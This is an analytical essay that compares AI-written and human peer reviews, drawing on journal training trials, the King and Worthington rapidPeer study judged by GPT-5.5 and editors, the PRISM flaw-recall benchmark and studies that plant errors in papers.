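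Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If each reviewer finds 29 percent of the major errors and misses errors independently of the others, two reviewers together find 50 percent and three find 64 percent. The real figures are probably lower, because some errors are much easier to find than others. Over 60 percent of the reviewers who rejected the Schroter papers noticed that the randomisation was biased, so a second reviewer would often have repeated that point.

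Human reviewers also miss naturally occurring faults. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. Such deficiencies are mostly omissions, which AI reviewers often miss too.

Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors, but only briefly. In *Effects of Training on Quality of Peer Review* (2004), Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-study package or no training. On the next paper, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 in the untrained group. Six months later, the advantage was no longer apparent. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of reports, although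 results varied widely between trials. In the one trial that recorded time, reviewers spent just under two hours on a paper with or without training.

### Paid experts against Claude Opus 4.8

Unpaid reviewers who can spare two hours may be a low standard for comparison. King and Worthington, two Harvard researchers, compared AI reviews with human reviews written under much better conditions. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback on a draft before they submit it to a journal. Specialists in the field choose the reviewer, who doesn't know the author's name. The service pays well, asks the reviewer to read the whole paper and write at least one and a half to two pages, and offers more paid work to reviewers who write good reports. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

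The researchers used every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, a total of 124 papers with 134 human reviews, since ten papers had two. People presumably wrote the papers, although some of the later authors may have used AI. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each paper once in each of two conditions:

- **Matched.** The model received the anonymised paper and rapidPeer's instructions to human reviewers, without any tools.
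- **Tuned.** The model received a prompt written for it and could search the web, which it did an average of 12.4 times per review.

GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged which review in each pair was better. It first decided from the paper alone which of seven areas applied, such as methods, framing or figures, so that a review of a paper without figures could not lose points for ignoring them. It then compared the reviews overall and in each area. GPT-5.5 judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a review won only if it was preferred both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

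EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that the AI review won 132 of the 134 pairs, and that in the other two, reversing the order changed the judge's choice. It also notes that a chart in the paper appears to show 134 wins. Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each, without knowing which reviews came from the AI, and preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. With so few judgements, the true rate could be anywhere between about 70 and 96 percent, and the range is wider if all three editors judged the same ten pairs.

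A win rate near 100 percent shows that GPT-5.5 consistently preferred the AI reviews, but the difference in quality may be small. The AI reviews could win every time even if each was only slightly better organised than its human counterpart.

### Wrong claims in the reviews

An audit of the matched reviews is more relevant to error checking. It compared claims in each review with the manuscript and counted a claim as incorrect if the manuscript contained evidence against it.

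| Reviewer | Claims assessed | Incorrect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, matched | 1,039 | 57 | 5.5% |
| Human expert | 956 | 152 | 15.9% |

The 1,039 assessments covered 959 different AI claims, probably because the audit counted the AI review twice for each paper with two human reviews. If so, the average AI review contained 0.4 incorrect claims and the average human review 1.1, even though the AI reviews made slightly more claims.

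These percentages are shares of the claims a reviewer made, not false-alarm rates. Claims the audit could not verify counted toward the total but not as errors, so a vague criticism could never count against a reviewer. The human reviewers may have been at a small disadvantage because they could consult supplementary files, and some of their claims may have depended on those files. If a language model checked the claims, it could have accepted some of Claude's mistakes because it misread the manuscript in the same way.

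### Checks on the judges

AI judges may prefer AI-written text, so King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. In a second test, they compared only reviews of similar length. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage in both tests.

Another weakness of the main comparison was that GPT-5.5 saw only the two reviews, not the paper. Suppose one review of the paper on night-shift nurses points out that the abstract and the table give different numbers of participants, while the other says the study ignored age. If the study did adjust for age, a judge would need the paper to know that the second criticism is wrong. When King and Worthington gave GPT-5.5 the full manuscripts, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs and never consistently preferred the human one.

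The editors did not read the manuscripts. The biologist Heng Li argues that they therefore could not judge a review's scientific depth. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that they may have lacked expertise in the papers' fields. Erz also objects that nearly all the papers were quantitative and that a language model had generated the areas of comparison. Dolan, however, describes these as rapidPeer's own evaluation areas.

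A judge from another company can still share the reviewer's errors, as Kohli's most strongly correlated pair of models came from two different companies. Rewriting a human review changes its style but not which points it makes. If Claude and GPT-5.5 both rate a request for another robustness test above a question about whether the theory makes sense, the judge will rate Claude's review higher whatever the style. The editors' judgements are the best evidence against this explanation, but there are only 30 of them.

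Some of the papers were several years old, so Claude might have seen later published versions in training. It could then have recognised a fault because the authors had since corrected it. King and Worthington tested for the effects of later knowledge, which the human reviewers could not have had.

King and Worthington had no list of known errors, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors either kind of reviewer missed. A review could win by giving clear, accurate and useful advice while overlooking a fatal mistake that the other review also overlooked. The experts may also have found fewer errors than they could have, because rapidPeer had asked them for constructive suggestions throughout the paper. The researchers also didn't measure whether authors improved their papers more after reading the AI reviews. Measuring that would require randomly assigning each author one kind of review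 and having other experts compare the revised papers.

### Journals with conflicting results

King and Worthington cite two comparisons at medical journals that reached different conclusions. Rajakumar and colleagues (2026) found that human reviewers of 119 *BMJ Open* articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. Zancanaro and colleagues (2026) asked two editors to rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing who had written each review. The editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria.

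These results can both be right, because the studies measured different things. An editor may rate a review highly because it is complete, polite and easy to act on, even if another review contains more distinct criticisms. Within a single set of reviews, the AI reviews could therefore get higher ratings even though the human reviews make more varied criticisms.

Another standard is how authors rate the reviews they receive. Li cites a study by Lemberger and colleagues (2026) in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Authors know their papers better than any editor, but they have reasons to prefer a review that requires less work. At AAAI-26, by contrast, respondents rated AI reviews higher on most criteria, although authors there didn't have to answer the AI reviews.

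### One list of flaws for people and models

*PRISM* (Loc, Viet and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI reviews with the same list of flaws, so it counts errors, which ratings from editors or authors do not. It uses 600 papers submitted to three large machine-learning conferences, along with their original human reviews. For each paper, a language model extracted every criticism from all the human and AI reviews, checked each one against the manuscript, merged duplicates, and labelled each remaining flaw critical or minor. A review's recall is the share of this pooled list that it contains.

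| Reviewer | Critical flaws found | Minor flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 31.1% | 25.3% |
| Reviewer2 | 64.4% | 47.0% |
| DeepReview | 34.9% | 23.1% |
| TreeReview | 24.5% | 31.6% |
| CycleReviewer | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| SEA | 19.7% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one prompt (60 papers) | 68.5% | 52.9% |

Reviewer2 through SEA are five specialised review systems. Three of them, including SEA, found fewer critical flaws than the human reviews did, while Reviewer2 found about twice as many. With a single prompt, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did at least as well as Reviewer2, but it was tested on only a tenth of the papers. Whether AI or human reviewers appear better at finding critical flaws therefore depends on which system is tested.

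The percentages overstate true recall because the list leaves out any flaw that every reviewer missed. Suppose a person raises 5 valid flaws and an AI reviewer raises 10, with 3 in common. The list then contains 12 flaws, so measured recall is 42 percent for the person and 83 percent for the AI reviewer. If the paper has 30 flaws, their true recall is 17 and 33 percent. The AI reviewer finds twice as many flaws in either case, so comparisons between reviewers are more reliable than the percentages.

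They are reliable only if the flaws on the list are real, and the check against the manuscript was probably too lenient. Experts agreed with 76.8 percent of a sample of the model's decisions on whether a criticism was valid, and its F1 score was 0.875. A checker that accepted every criticism would have scored about the same on both measures if the experts considered 77 percent of the criticisms valid. Loc and colleagues acknowledge that the model seldom rejected generic criticisms. A request for more baselines fits almost any machine-learning paper, so a system that makes many such requests can raise its recall without understanding the paper.

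For the same reason, the shares of invalid criticisms, 3.6 percent for Reviewer2 and 16.2 percent for CycleReviewer, are minimums. The comparison of recall is more reliable in one respect, because Reviewer2 remained the best of the five systems when Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the original judge model.

### Flaws that only one person noticed

Of the flaws that human reviewers raised in *PRISM*, 83.6 percent were raised by only one reviewer. The figure may be partly inflated, because a model merged the duplicates and would list a problem twice if it failed to match two descriptions of it. But Kim and colleagues also found very little overlap between human reviewers of Nature-family papers, so reviewers probably do notice mostly different problems.

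A flaw that only one person raised was almost as likely to pass the check as one that several people raised (94.2 against 96.4 percent). This is weak evidence, since nearly every flaw passed. Stronger evidence comes from the experts, who judged 53 flaws in their sample to be both valid and critical even though only one reviewer had raised each. A journal that acted only on criticisms from at least two reviewers would have ignored all 53.

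An AI reviewer may find more than any one person and still miss much of what three people find together, so replacing three human reviewers with one AI reviewer is riskier than replacing only one of them. A second person usually adds new points, while a second AI reviewer is more likely to repeat those of the first.

Loc and colleagues also found that human reviewers caught a larger share of the critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, by about 5 percentage points. The AI systems showed no clear difference, which the researchers interpret as AI reviewers applying the same standard regardless of a paper's merit. An error checker, though, should ideally catch the same share of flaws in good and bad papers. The difference among human reviewers may also be partly circular, because committees used these same reviews to decide which papers to reject.

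### Why the comparisons disagree

The studies differed in nearly everything that could affect the result.

| Comparison | Field | AI reviewer | How the researchers compared reviews | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Worthington | Mostly quantitative social science | Claude Opus 4.8 | Preferences of GPT-5.5 and three editors | AI better |
| Rajakumar and colleagues | Medicine | ChatGPT | Detail and variety of the points raised | People better |
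| Zancanaro and colleagues | Cardiology | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini | Ratings by two editors | AI better on five of seven criteria |
| Loc and colleagues | Machine learning | Five systems and two general models | Share of a pooled list of flaws | Depends on the system |

The choice of model or system can reverse the result. *PRISM* shows this most clearly because all five specialised systems reviewed the same papers under the same scoring rules. The prompt can matter too, as it did in the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, but it doesn't seem to explain King and Worthington's result, since the AI reviews won by wide margins with either prompt.

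The effects of the judge and the field are harder to isolate. Editors, authors and models rated different reviews in different studies, so nobody knows whether the cardiology journal's editors would have agreed with the authors in the Lemberger study. The cardiology journal and *BMJ Open* are both medical, yet their results conflict, so the field alone can't explain the disagreement. A useful next study would have authors, editors and a model judge the same reviews, and would separately count the errors in those reviews.

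The quality of the human reviews also varied. King and Worthington used paid experts, while the machine-learning conferences relied on overworked volunteers. Loc and colleagues cite estimates that 17 to 21 percent of recent conference reviews involved AI assistance, so their "human" figure partly reflects people working with AI.

### The same planted errors for people and models

Comparing AI and human reviewers directly requires both to review papers with known errors. Li describes an October 2026 preprint by Brian and colleagues that did this with clinical trials. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), an article in the Russian magazine N + 1 apparently about the same experiment, reports that language models found methodological errors better than people did and that Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 99 percent. *AI sprawdziła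 badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report from Geekweek Interia, also says GPT and Claude caught far more errors in medical studies than people did and worked faster.

Li objects that spotting planted errors has little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences. This objection is a good reason not to treat the result as a measure of overall review quality, but it matters less when the task is to find errors. The researchers' choice of errors is a greater concern. Textbooks on clinical trials cover faulty randomisation and similar mistakes, so a model may find them more easily than the omissions that Litvak's systems missed in psychology papers.

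If 99 percent is the share of errors that Opus 5.5 caught, the test was also too easy to show whether a panel is worth having, because more reviewers could raise recall by only one percentage point. No study yet seems to have given the same planted errors to people and to an AI panel that combines its reviewers' findings. Wei and colleagues estimated that eight models were worth 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers in scoring, and the AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer matched a human committee at predicting acceptance. Neither result shows how many errors the reviewers caught.

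Without such a study, we can make a rough calculation. Suppose a human reviewer catches 30 percent of errors, as in the journal trials, and misses errors independently of the AI reviewers.

| Existing review | Recall alone | Recall with one more person |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 30% | 51% |
| One AI reviewer | 70% | 79% |
| AI panel | 90% | 93% |

The AI figures are illustrative, though single models and pooled reviews have reached similar levels in tests with planted errors. Adding a human reviewer raises the share of errors caught by 21 percentage points when the first review is by another person, but by only 3 when it is by the AI panel. The real gain over the panel would be smaller if the errors it misses are hard for everyone to catch, and larger if they are mainly ones that language models tend to miss, which might include omissions.

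A person might also contribute more by checking the panel's findings than by writing another general review. Loc and colleagues suggest testing whether a human who validates an AI-written list of flaws can raise recall without adding invalid criticisms. But seeing the list could make the person less likely to look for other flaws, so the test should also have some people record their own findings first.

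For AI-written papers, access to the underlying files could matter more than whether the reviewer is an AI or a human. A verifier agent can search thousands of lines of logs to find the run that produced a number, but a person with two hours for the whole paper probably won't. A fair comparison would therefore give both the same files and record how long each spent on them.
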